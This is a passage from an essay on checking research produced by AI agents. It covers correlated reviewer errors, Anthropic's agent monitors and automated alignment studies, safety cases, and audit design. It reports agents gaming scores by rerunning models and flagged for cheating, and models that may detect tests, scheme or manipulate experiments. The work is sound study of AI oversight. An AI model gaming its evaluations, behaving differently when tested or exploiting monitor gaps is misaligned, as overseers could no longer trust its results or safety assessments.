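With r = 1, the correlation is 1 when reviewers verify everything, 0.89 when they verify half and 0.74 when they verify a tenth. In the formula, every score is part verification and part guesswork. If reviewers verify some papers fully and others not at all, as the model's stated assumption implies, 1 − q should not be squared, and the last two figures fall to 0.82 and 0.73.

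An AI system trained to predict human scores leaves q unchanged and reproduces the error. You et al. therefore want AI to check the work itself, for instance by running code or comparing it with the paper's description. They also show that when q is low enough and superficial polish takes little enough effort, authors gain most by making no effort to be right. They call this collapse inevitable if checking capacity stays fixed while claims multiply. But capacity can grow, and in parts of mathematics it already has, greatly.

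This objection applies only partly to King and Worthington's system. It was not trained to predict scores, and they checked its claims against the manuscripts. But most of their comparisons measured how good a review seemed to a judge, not whether it caught the errors that mattered.

### When two checkers make the same mistakes

One response to an imperfect checker is to add another, but this helps less if both miss the same faults. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

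m² + ρm(1 − m).

| First checker misses | Second checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% | 60% | 0 | 12% |

In the last row, the second checker is much worse than the first but makes independent mistakes. It is as useful as a second good checker whose misses correlate at 0.5 with the first's. Human reviewers could therefore be worth keeping even if AI reviewers are better, as long as the humans notice different things. A reviewer who reads the AI's report first may lose some of that independence.

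Adding more checkers of the same kind may help very little. Two checkers' misses could have a correlation of 0.5 if neither can detect one fault in nine and each misses a tenth of the others. A third checker like them would lower the share of faults missed by all only from 12% to 11.2%, and no number of additional checkers could bring it below 11.1%. Three fully independent checkers with the same individual miss rate, 20%, would together miss 0.8%.

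AI models can make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. If they read only the manuscript, none of them can detect a fault that appears only in the data. *M2F* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into Lean, uses AI reviewers to sort statements but relies on a human expert to approve them, because the reviewing models can fail in the same way as the model that wrote the statements. PulseAugur, an AI-written news digest, describes a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 overlapped excessively in their criticisms of papers. This doesn't prove that they also miss the same faults, but it is a reason to test whether they do.

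A journal could measure the correlation between two checkers' misses by planting errors. If it planted 200 errors and each checker missed 40, it would expect them to have 8 misses in common by chance. If they had 24 in common, the correlation would be 0.5.

### Which claims machines can check most cheaply

The table ranks kinds of claim by the resources a machine needs to check them, from fewest to most, assuming that authors supply the necessary files.

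| Kind of claim | What a machine can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a formal proof | Check every step | Confirm that the formal statement and assumptions are right |
| A number calculated from shared data and code | Rerun the code | Decide whether the data and code are sound |
| A theorem proved only in ordinary prose | Translate it into Lean, or look for gaps | Fill gaps and check the translation |
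| A conclusion that depends on the choice of analysis | Run many alternatives | Decide which alternatives are reasonable |
| A judgement that a study's design supports its conclusion | Write a detailed critique | Weigh the critique and look for faults it missed |
| An effect in people, animals or materials | Predict, unreliably, whether it would replicate | Collect new data |

The order is approximate, and translating a long proof can take more work than repeating a simple survey. A single paper can also contain several of these claims. An agent might rerun a clinical trial's analysis in minutes and find an error in the statistics, but someone would have to recruit other patients and wait to find out whether the drug works in them.

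## How automated AI research is checked, and which errors may survive

Automated AI research is research on AI systems in which AI agents choose, run or interpret the experiments. Most of these experiments run on computers, so an agent can take a study from the first idea to the final analysis. Developers can use the results to decide how to train their next models and whether those models are safe to release.

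### How much of the work agents do

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that the company put the figure at about 90% in October, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting code.

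More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company thinks almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would with no AI. But in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Staff may have overestimated their gains. They may also finish their own tasks much faster while the whole programme speeds up less, because it has to wait for computing time and decisions.

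In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude also leads 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, messages and documents. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The share was below 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude models produced these ratings from records that outsiders can't see, so the 26% figure is itself a result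 of automated research that needs checking.

### What reviewers catch

A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. After examining past incidents on its chat service, Anthropic estimated that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third of them would be a substantial improvement. But the sample leaves out the bugs that engineers did catch, and Claude might have missed some of those. The result therefore supports adding Claude to human review, but it doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers. Anthropic also describes the faulty code as its engineers' work. Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in its own code, because it could overlook the same things when reviewing as it did when writing.

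Human review has meanwhile become a bottleneck. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If that part used to take a share p of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Suppose that writing a change used to take 80% of the time and reviewing it took 20%. If writing becomes eight times as fast, the whole process becomes only 3.3 times as fast, and review now takes two-thirds of the time. Even if writing took no time at all, the process could be only five times as fast as before. An organisation that wants to go faster than that has to review less, or let machines do more of the reviewing.

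Anthropic also monitors what its agents do, mostly by machine. In August 2026, agents made more than a billion decisions, and a live monitor blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact and sends the roughly 50 most urgent to people. Both systems look for dangerous actions, so they would probably not flag an agent for misinterpreting an experiment, which isn't dangerous at the time.

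### A laboratory compared with a journal

In some ways, an AI laboratory can check research more easily than a journal can. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents record every failed idea by default, whereas scientists usually publish only what worked. In Nissen and colleagues' model, leaving failures unpublished lets false claims become accepted. A laboratory with complete logs can count how many methods an agent tried before it reported the best one.

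Repeating an agent's experiment is also cheap. In Wen and colleagues' study, an hour of an agent's work cost about $22, including computing. Each replication in the cancer biology project cost about $53,000, partly because the replicating teams had to find out what the original team had done. An agent leaves its code behind, so another agent can rerun it.

The disadvantage is that few outsiders can do this. Anyone with the money and skill can try to repeat a published psychology experiment, but only a company's own staff can normally experiment on its unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its internal risk assessors. It has also published the code for both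 of the studies below. Outsiders can repeat most of the experiments, which used models that anyone can download, but not the ones on Anthropic's own models.

Agents can also produce more results in a few days than people could check by rerunning them, and companies decide what to do with those results while competing with one another. Even when reruns are easy, they help only if someone independent has time to study them. Rerunning an agent's code tests only whether the result can be reproduced, not whether it holds for other data or models.

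### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of its open problems is how people could train a system more capable than themselves, since they would sometimes misjudge its answers. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model takes the human's place in training a stronger one.

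In April 2026 Wen and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak teacher's labels for the training examples were often wrong, and the agents had to find a way for the stronger student to learn from them anyway. The researchers measured success as the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

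The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap between them would bring the student to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Each agent then got a workspace, a vague starting direction and access to a forum for sharing findings. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results themselves. In five days, with 800 hours of combined work, they recovered 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

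The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day would have spent 112 hours, and they only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they could adjust their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend trying the agents' ideas on new datasets.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports scores for the two methods tested this way. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on a mathematics task and 47% on a coding task, still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on coding. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's guesses from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

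The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The improvement was half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on the original task. The test therefore doesn't show how the method that recovered 97% would do at that scale. The tested method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and combines this with the student's own prediction. On the production data, the student's predictions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting those predictions might have made the method work.

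### Ten failures and a hidden test

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had stricter checks. In it, agents tried to reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, inventing facts, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

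Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways of training the model and tried them, using about 30 minutes of training on one processor per attempt. Three to five tests measured each failure. For each test, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which multiplies n results and takes the nth root, so that an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another. If a method closes 80%, 40% and 0% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero.

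Several other checks made it harder to get a good score without a real improvement:

- The agents never saw the questions in the tests, and nobody told them that there was another, hidden test for each failure.
- Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system froze this paper before any results came in, much like a preregistration.
- An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.
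- A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

On the hidden tests, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten failures. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also held for almost every failure in conversations where another AI model invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because results did not carry over when agents worked towards a single test.

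For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't test and revise them. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and found that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

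Part of the agents' lead may be luck, because their score is the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best one would appear about 8 points better than it was. The best of four equally good human ideas, each averaged over three training runs, would appear less than 2 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues accept that their scores are biased upwards and do not treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and humans. They suggest that people should choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

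The study also included a trial closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one reached 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had far more extensive alignment training, scored 72%. The agent's result was better than the one in April's production test, but this time the agent worked directly on the target model, so its method didn't have to transfer from a smaller one.

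### The argument for undetected errors

Both studies gave the agents a score to improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with the parts of alignment research that have no reliable score. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

They consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to find out whether the next generation is safe. It ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the new model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. This could take the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either. They argue that such agents could still produce a convincing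 but wrong assessment, and that people could release a dangerous model because of it. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Safety assessments depend on fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success. On fuzzy tasks, even experts may disagree about what counts as success. Deciding what a model's test results imply about its behaviour after release is a fuzzy task.
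2. People's judgement on many of these tasks is systematically flawed. This isn't true of every fuzzy task, since people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one.
3. Training pushes agents towards the errors that reviewers miss. If people reward research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be ones they can't see. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think of looking for, or use arguments that no human can follow.
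4. The evidence is correlated. Agents with the same training may repeat each other's mistakes, and many studies may depend on the same assumption.
5. People can't safely learn from failure. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. But if an assessment is wrong about a very capable model, people may find out only after the model has done serious harm.

The fourth premise applies even if every individual study is sound. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the studies are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, some fifty times higher, even if reviewers check each study carefully and find nothing wrong.

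### How the two studies bear on it

The first premise fits both studies, although their tasks look well defined. Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, but people still had to do fuzzy work before and after the agents' part. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had to decide which tests really measured deception or sycophancy. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that they did this partly by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each test. Someone also had to decide what a 97% score on two small models implied about large ones, and the production test suggests that it implied little.

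Agents also seem to have their largest lead on crisp tasks. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up some training code, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Choosing the next step in a research session is a fuzzier task. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion in 64% of 129 cases where the researcher had gone off course, but in only about 20% of 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well.

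The second premise also has some support. Wen and colleagues expected many of the agents' directions to fail and were wrong about several, and human ideas gave the agents no advantage in August. But in each case an experiment showed which ideas worked. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about judgements that no experiment settles in time. They mention the luminiferous ether, Mastroianni's example of science correcting itself. That correction depended on experiments and took decades.

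On the third premise, the studies show that a strict enough test can remove much of the pressure. The April agents could tune their methods to the score, and their results transferred unevenly. The August agents couldn't see the hidden tests and improved on all ten. Researchers caught some agents gaming the scoring in both studies, but that doesn't show how many attempts they missed. Neither study tested the mechanism that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which people train agents by rewarding research they approve of.

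So far, people can follow the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying them than they would have needed to devise them. They expect ideas that are harder to follow if agents optimize only for the score. In the August study, methods became more complex over the course of a run for every failure. In the April study, complexity rose at first and then levelled off while the scores kept improving.

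Without separate starting directions, the April agents quickly settled on similar ideas. In August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, which dominated the earlier research that the agents had read. Claude models also did nearly all the work on these methods. They surveyed the literature, proposed the methods, approved the code, conducted the behavioural audits and judged the results. If Claude models share a mistaken idea of what sycophancy looks like, several of these checks could miss the same error. The hidden tests offer some protection because other researchers wrote them.

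The study also shows how hard it is to combine results. With a few hundred questions per test, a method could lower the model's score by roughly 11 points and still pass the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues write that this check rules out a collapse but can't show that nothing changed. Every method passed, although the ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. If the cases were independent and scores were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability of all ten falling would be one in 1,024. But the ten cases used only five different models, so they are not independent. If they count as only five independent results, the probability is one in 32. The strength of the evidence depends on how the cases are related, but either way there was probably a real loss that no single check detected. Readers can notice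 the pattern because the researchers reported all the figures.

The two studies can't test the fifth premise, because the mistakes in them were harmless. When a method failed on a small model, the agent tried another. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Their argument is strongest if the first serious failure comes without warning. If models became dangerous gradually, people could first learn from smaller failures of the same kind. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them, and agents can't work on a failure that nobody measures.

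### Models that suspect a test

Tests are also weaker evidence if a model can detect that it is being tested. In the trial on the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being tested. This kept the training from making the problem worse, but it did not remove any awareness the model already had.

A good test result is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would be less likely to achieve it. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 3.2. If the unsafe model instead suspects a test 90% of the time, and behaves as well as a safe one when it does, it would pass about 89% of the time, and a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.07.

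This example assumes the worst, since a model can suspect it is being tested without behaving any differently. But someone has to find out whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour before relying on the results, and this is the kind of fuzzy task that worries Bowkis and colleagues. They add that an agent might accidentally reveal a test, for example by putting the word "scheming" in the name of a file that the model can see.

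### Automating the checkable work first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, took a more hopeful position in 2025. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a measurement improved | Reducing how often a model is sycophantic |
| Normal science | Test predictions by experiment, or check the mathematics | Finding out what causes a model to deceive |
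| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Identifying new threats, or building a safety case |

People have historically judged the first two kinds well but the third poorly, and disagreements about the third can last indefinitely. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the checkable work first. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest. The aim is research as good as the best human experts produce, which should be easier to judge than a superhuman system's work.

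One such experiment would test debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers could use questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, and count how often the judge gets them right. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, as the BMJ did with papers it sent to reviewers, and see whether AI help lets people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on even harder problems.

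Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI to do other work that is hard to evaluate, such as biology or business strategy, so they have reason to improve evaluation in general. But the improvements might arrive too late, and a mistake in a safety case could do far more harm than a failed product.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even work that looks checkable contains many small judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the responses. They also doubt that success on easier tasks can establish success on harder ones, because nobody can measure whether it carries over without already being able to mark the harder tasks. Debate and similar methods break a question into parts, but they offer no good way to combine the answers when they are uncertain and correlated.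 Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after days of an agent's work, so research on them could progress more slowly than research on making models more capable.

The two Anthropic studies partly support each side. In the April study, two of the methods carried over well from chat to mathematics but much less well to coding, and another gained almost nothing in production. The researchers could see these shortfalls only because they had correct answers for every task. In the August study, a wider range of tests produced improvements that carried over much better, which supports Carlsmith's view that experiments can teach people a great deal about how results generalise. But both studies looked at how well methods of training a model carry over. Neither tested whether an agent that is good at crisp research is also good at judging a safety case.

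Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues partly agree. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual and that a scheming model could manipulate the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a fuzzy task helps as long as people can judge the parts better than the whole. Both also suggest similar experiments, such as giving agents the notes from finished research projects the agents have never seen, or having one AI team hide errors in a collection of papers while another helps people find them. Carlsmith's plan would look much more practical if people with AI help could find most of the hidden errors, including those that come from combining the papers wrongly. Otherwise, a laboratory would have little reason to trust a safety assessment just because its reviewers had found nothing wrong with it.

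## Designing the checks inside an automated research programme

Two researchers at Purdue University have already run a research programme that produced work faster than they could check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of commercial coding agents a short description of a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs on five subjects in optimization and the physical sciences. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked themselves, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

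Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 1,000 results a week and its reviewers can check 50. The laboratory has to decide what the reviewers should check. Machines can rerun the code for all 1,000 results, so the reviewers can concentrate on problems that a rerun wouldn't detect, such as an experiment that measured the wrong thing. The experience of journals, and of auditors in other fields, supports seven rules for such a laboratory.

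### Fix the plan before the result

Psychologists reported far fewer positive results when journals approved their plans in advance, as in registered reports. A laboratory can enforce the same rule automatically. Before an experiment runs, the agent writes down its prediction, its planned analysis and the number of runs it will do, and the system locks the file. The agents in Anthropic's August study froze their method papers this way. Chen and colleagues also tied approval to the exact code, so an agent that edited the code needed approval again, and the scoring system did not score anything unapproved.

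Freezing the method did not stop agents from rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score. A monitor searched the agents' records afterwards and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, 26 of them for such reruns. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will score about 4.6 points above the method's true average. The plan should therefore fix the number of runs, and the agent should report their average.

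Requiring a locked analysis plan adds little work, because an agent can write one in minutes and another agent can compare it with the code. The main difficulty is that much good research is exploratory, and nobody can plan how to analyse a result they don't expect. The laboratory could let agents explore freely and require a locked plan only when someone wants to build on a result. The agent would then repeat the experiment under the plan, so each result that people use would take two experiments instead of one.

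### Check most deeply what others depend on

Researchers don't reliably retest even highly cited clinical findings. A laboratory could do better if it recorded which earlier results each new one relies on. Ma's blueprints could serve as a template, since they label each link between claims and evidence, for instance as "supports" or "contradicts". Building a blueprint is extra work for an author, but an agent could record the links as it goes. Reviewers would then start with results that support a decision to release a model, or that many later results use.

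*AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* proposes a score for ranking possible checks. It multiplies six quantities: the reviewer's competence, the reviewer's independence, the uncertainty of the claim, the consequences if it is wrong, how little anyone has checked it, and how much a check of that depth would add. It then divides by the cost. Because the quantities multiply, a claim that everyone considers settled gets a low score however much depends on it. A mistaken assumption shared by the whole laboratory would get a low score for the same reason, so reviewers should sometimes check claims that seem settled.

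Agents would probably do most of the sorting. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent picks a few key papers, people no longer have to combine a huge body of evidence, but they have to trust the agent's choice. They suggest instead that an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent reads only these studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the laboratory scores the condensed version by how accurate the predictions are. Reviewers would have much less to read, but they would still have to look for mistakes in the original research, because a condensed version could score well by reproducing them.

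### Audit a random sample as well

Checks chosen for their importance can't show how common faults are, because the chosen results aren't typical. A random sample can. Suppose a share p of all results are faulty, and an audit of a faulty result catches the fault with probability d. The chance that n random audits find nothing is

(1 − pd)ⁿ.

If 1% of results are faulty and auditors catch every fault, the chance of finding no fault falls below 5% at 299 audits. A laboratory that has audited 299 results and found no fault can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are faulty. If auditors miss half the faults, the laboratory needs 598 audits that find no fault to say the same.

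| Share of faults an audit catches | Clean audits needed | Weeks at 50 audits a week | Weeks at 20 audits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 6 | 15 |
| 50% | 598 | 12 | 30 |
| 30% | 998 | 20 | 50 |

The last row is close to the rate at which the BMJ's reviewers caught major errors. If the audits find even one fault, the laboratory has to wait longer. With perfect auditors, it would need 473 audits instead of 299. The calculation also assumes that the fault rate stays the same. If the laboratory switches to a new model in week eight, the audits from the first seven weeks are weak evidence about the new model's results.

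Random audits are poor at finding rare, serious faults. A fault rate just under 1% still allows almost ten faulty results a week. Suppose only one result a week is faulty, but it makes a dangerous model look safe. Fifty random audits a week have a 5% chance of including that result, and if auditors catch half of faults, a 2.5% chance of catching it. After six weeks, the laboratory has a 14% chance of having caught even one of the six faults. To show that the fault rate is below 0.1%, these auditors would need about 5,990 audits that find no faults, which would take 120 weeks.

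Suppose that each of these mistakes is in one of the 25 results on which a release decision rests. Reviewers who check all 25 will read each faulty result and have at least an even chance of catching the mistake. But they would never look at a faulty result that nobody had recognized as important. The laboratory therefore needs targeted checks for the results it knows are important and random audits for the others.

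Audits may also make researchers more careful. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, added audits to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which careless laboratories outcompete careful ones. Without audits, only 0.2% of simulations avoided a decline into carelessness. When auditors examined 1.94% of all papers, 95% avoided it, at an estimated cost of $169 for every paper published. The auditors looked at a laboratory's whole record, and audits achieved almost nothing unless the audited laboratory and its close relations then took more care. Audits also failed when standards were already low at the start.

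An AI agent has no reputation to protect, so it won't take more care just because an audit is possible. Staff would have to use the audits to change the agents' instructions or training. But agents trained on what auditors catch may end up making only the mistakes that auditors miss.

### Plant errors to measure the reviewers

The arithmetic above requires a value for d, the share of faults that an audit catches. Audits alone can't supply it, since nobody knows how many faults they missed. The BMJ planted errors in papers to measure how many its reviewers caught, but only as an experiment. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, does this routinely.

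*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how one laboratory tests its analysts with invented cases. Since 2015 a separate quality division has created these cases and sent them through the police property room with real evidence. By 2018 it aimed to have them make up 5% of each section's casework. Analysts had completed 901 by the end of that year and had recognized 51 as tests. Some had handwriting too neat for a police officer. One examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it. The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for each correct guess, charged them a dollar for a wrong one, and used their reasons to make later cases more realistic.

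The secrecy is worth this trouble. In a 1977 study cited by Hundl and colleagues, forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew to be tests. *Blind testing in firearms*, which covers the same Houston programme, also notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Likewise, if AI reviewers can tell which errors were planted, a laboratory could overestimate d.

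Houston's analysts completed all 901 invented cases satisfactorily, but these may have been easier than real ones. For instance, each DNA sample came from a single person, whereas real evidence can contain DNA from several people. The programme did reveal faults in procedure, such as when a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request for fingerprint analysis. Supplies cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples, and Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

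How well an AI reviewer scores on a test depends on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. On the revised set, the best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems missed only seven, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A laboratory that plants only wrong statements would therefore overestimate its reviewers. Litvak also warns that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones in real papers.

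A laboratory also cannot rely on someone else's figure for d. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. The researchers also gave the AI reviewers a clean copy of each paper to count false alarms, which were below 10% for most systems.

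In the example, a separate team could plant five errors a week in copies of real results and remove the copies before anyone used them. After 12 weeks, the reviewers would have seen 60 planted errors. If they caught 30, the best estimate of d would be 50%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. At the lower end, 37%, the laboratory would need 809 clean audits instead of 598. Even after a year, the estimate would cover only the kinds of error that the team had thought to plant.

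### Use checkers unlike the producer

Two checkers that share blind spots are worth little more than one, and AI models share many. When a panel of n judges votes, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data, and measured an average correlation of 0.36. By the formula they were worth 2.6 independent judges, and no number of extra judges like them could raise this above 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a figure of 2.2 for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent judges would hardly ever have all failed together. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5, even when they were unanimous.

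Using models from different companies helps, but perhaps not much. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. More accurate models also share more of their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), so the problem may grow as models improve.

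None of these studies tested the review of research, where results are somewhat better. In Litvak's test, pooling every system's comments raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, while running the same model three times caught no more errors. Pooling works better than voting here because only one system has to notice an error, provided someone can confirm it. But confirming the comments takes time, and the best single system made 512 of them on the ten papers. Nobody checked how many were right.

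Checkers can also differ in what they read. One of the systems Zubeldia and colleagues tested fetches the papers a manuscript cites and compares them with the manuscript's claims. It caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the other models' training data already seemed to cover the literature. An automated laboratory's newest results won't be in any model's training data, so its reviewers should probably read the underlying logs and data instead of the agent's summary.

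The checker's incentives matter too. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The researchers then randomly chose half of 473 factories for a new system with four changes:

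- they assigned the auditors at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- a technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some readings, with a 20% chance of a visit;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, they can't tell how much each contributed.

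A laboratory could copy most of this. Someone outside a project would assign its reviewers, and the reviewers' pay and promotion would not depend on whether the model ships. Planted errors could partly replace the repeat visits, because the laboratory already knows the right answer. The hardest part may be using a different company's model, since that could mean showing unreleased research to a competitor. Running an open model in-house avoids this, but the laboratory would need a much stronger one than the two small open reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, which caught less than 3% of the errors.

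### Pay for errors found

Researchers gain little professionally by checking other people's work. The University of Bern's *ERROR* programme pays people to look for errors in published papers, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Reviewers get up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 depending on the severity of the errors they find, according to Dementia Researcher's *cash for catching scientific errors*. The programme has 250,000 francs for four years, which would cover 250 papers at the full fee with no bonuses.

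ERROR picks highly cited papers but needs each author's permission, because only the authors can supply the data and code. A laboratory already has the data and code, and could offer all its staff rewards for finding errors, with larger rewards for errors in results that many others use.

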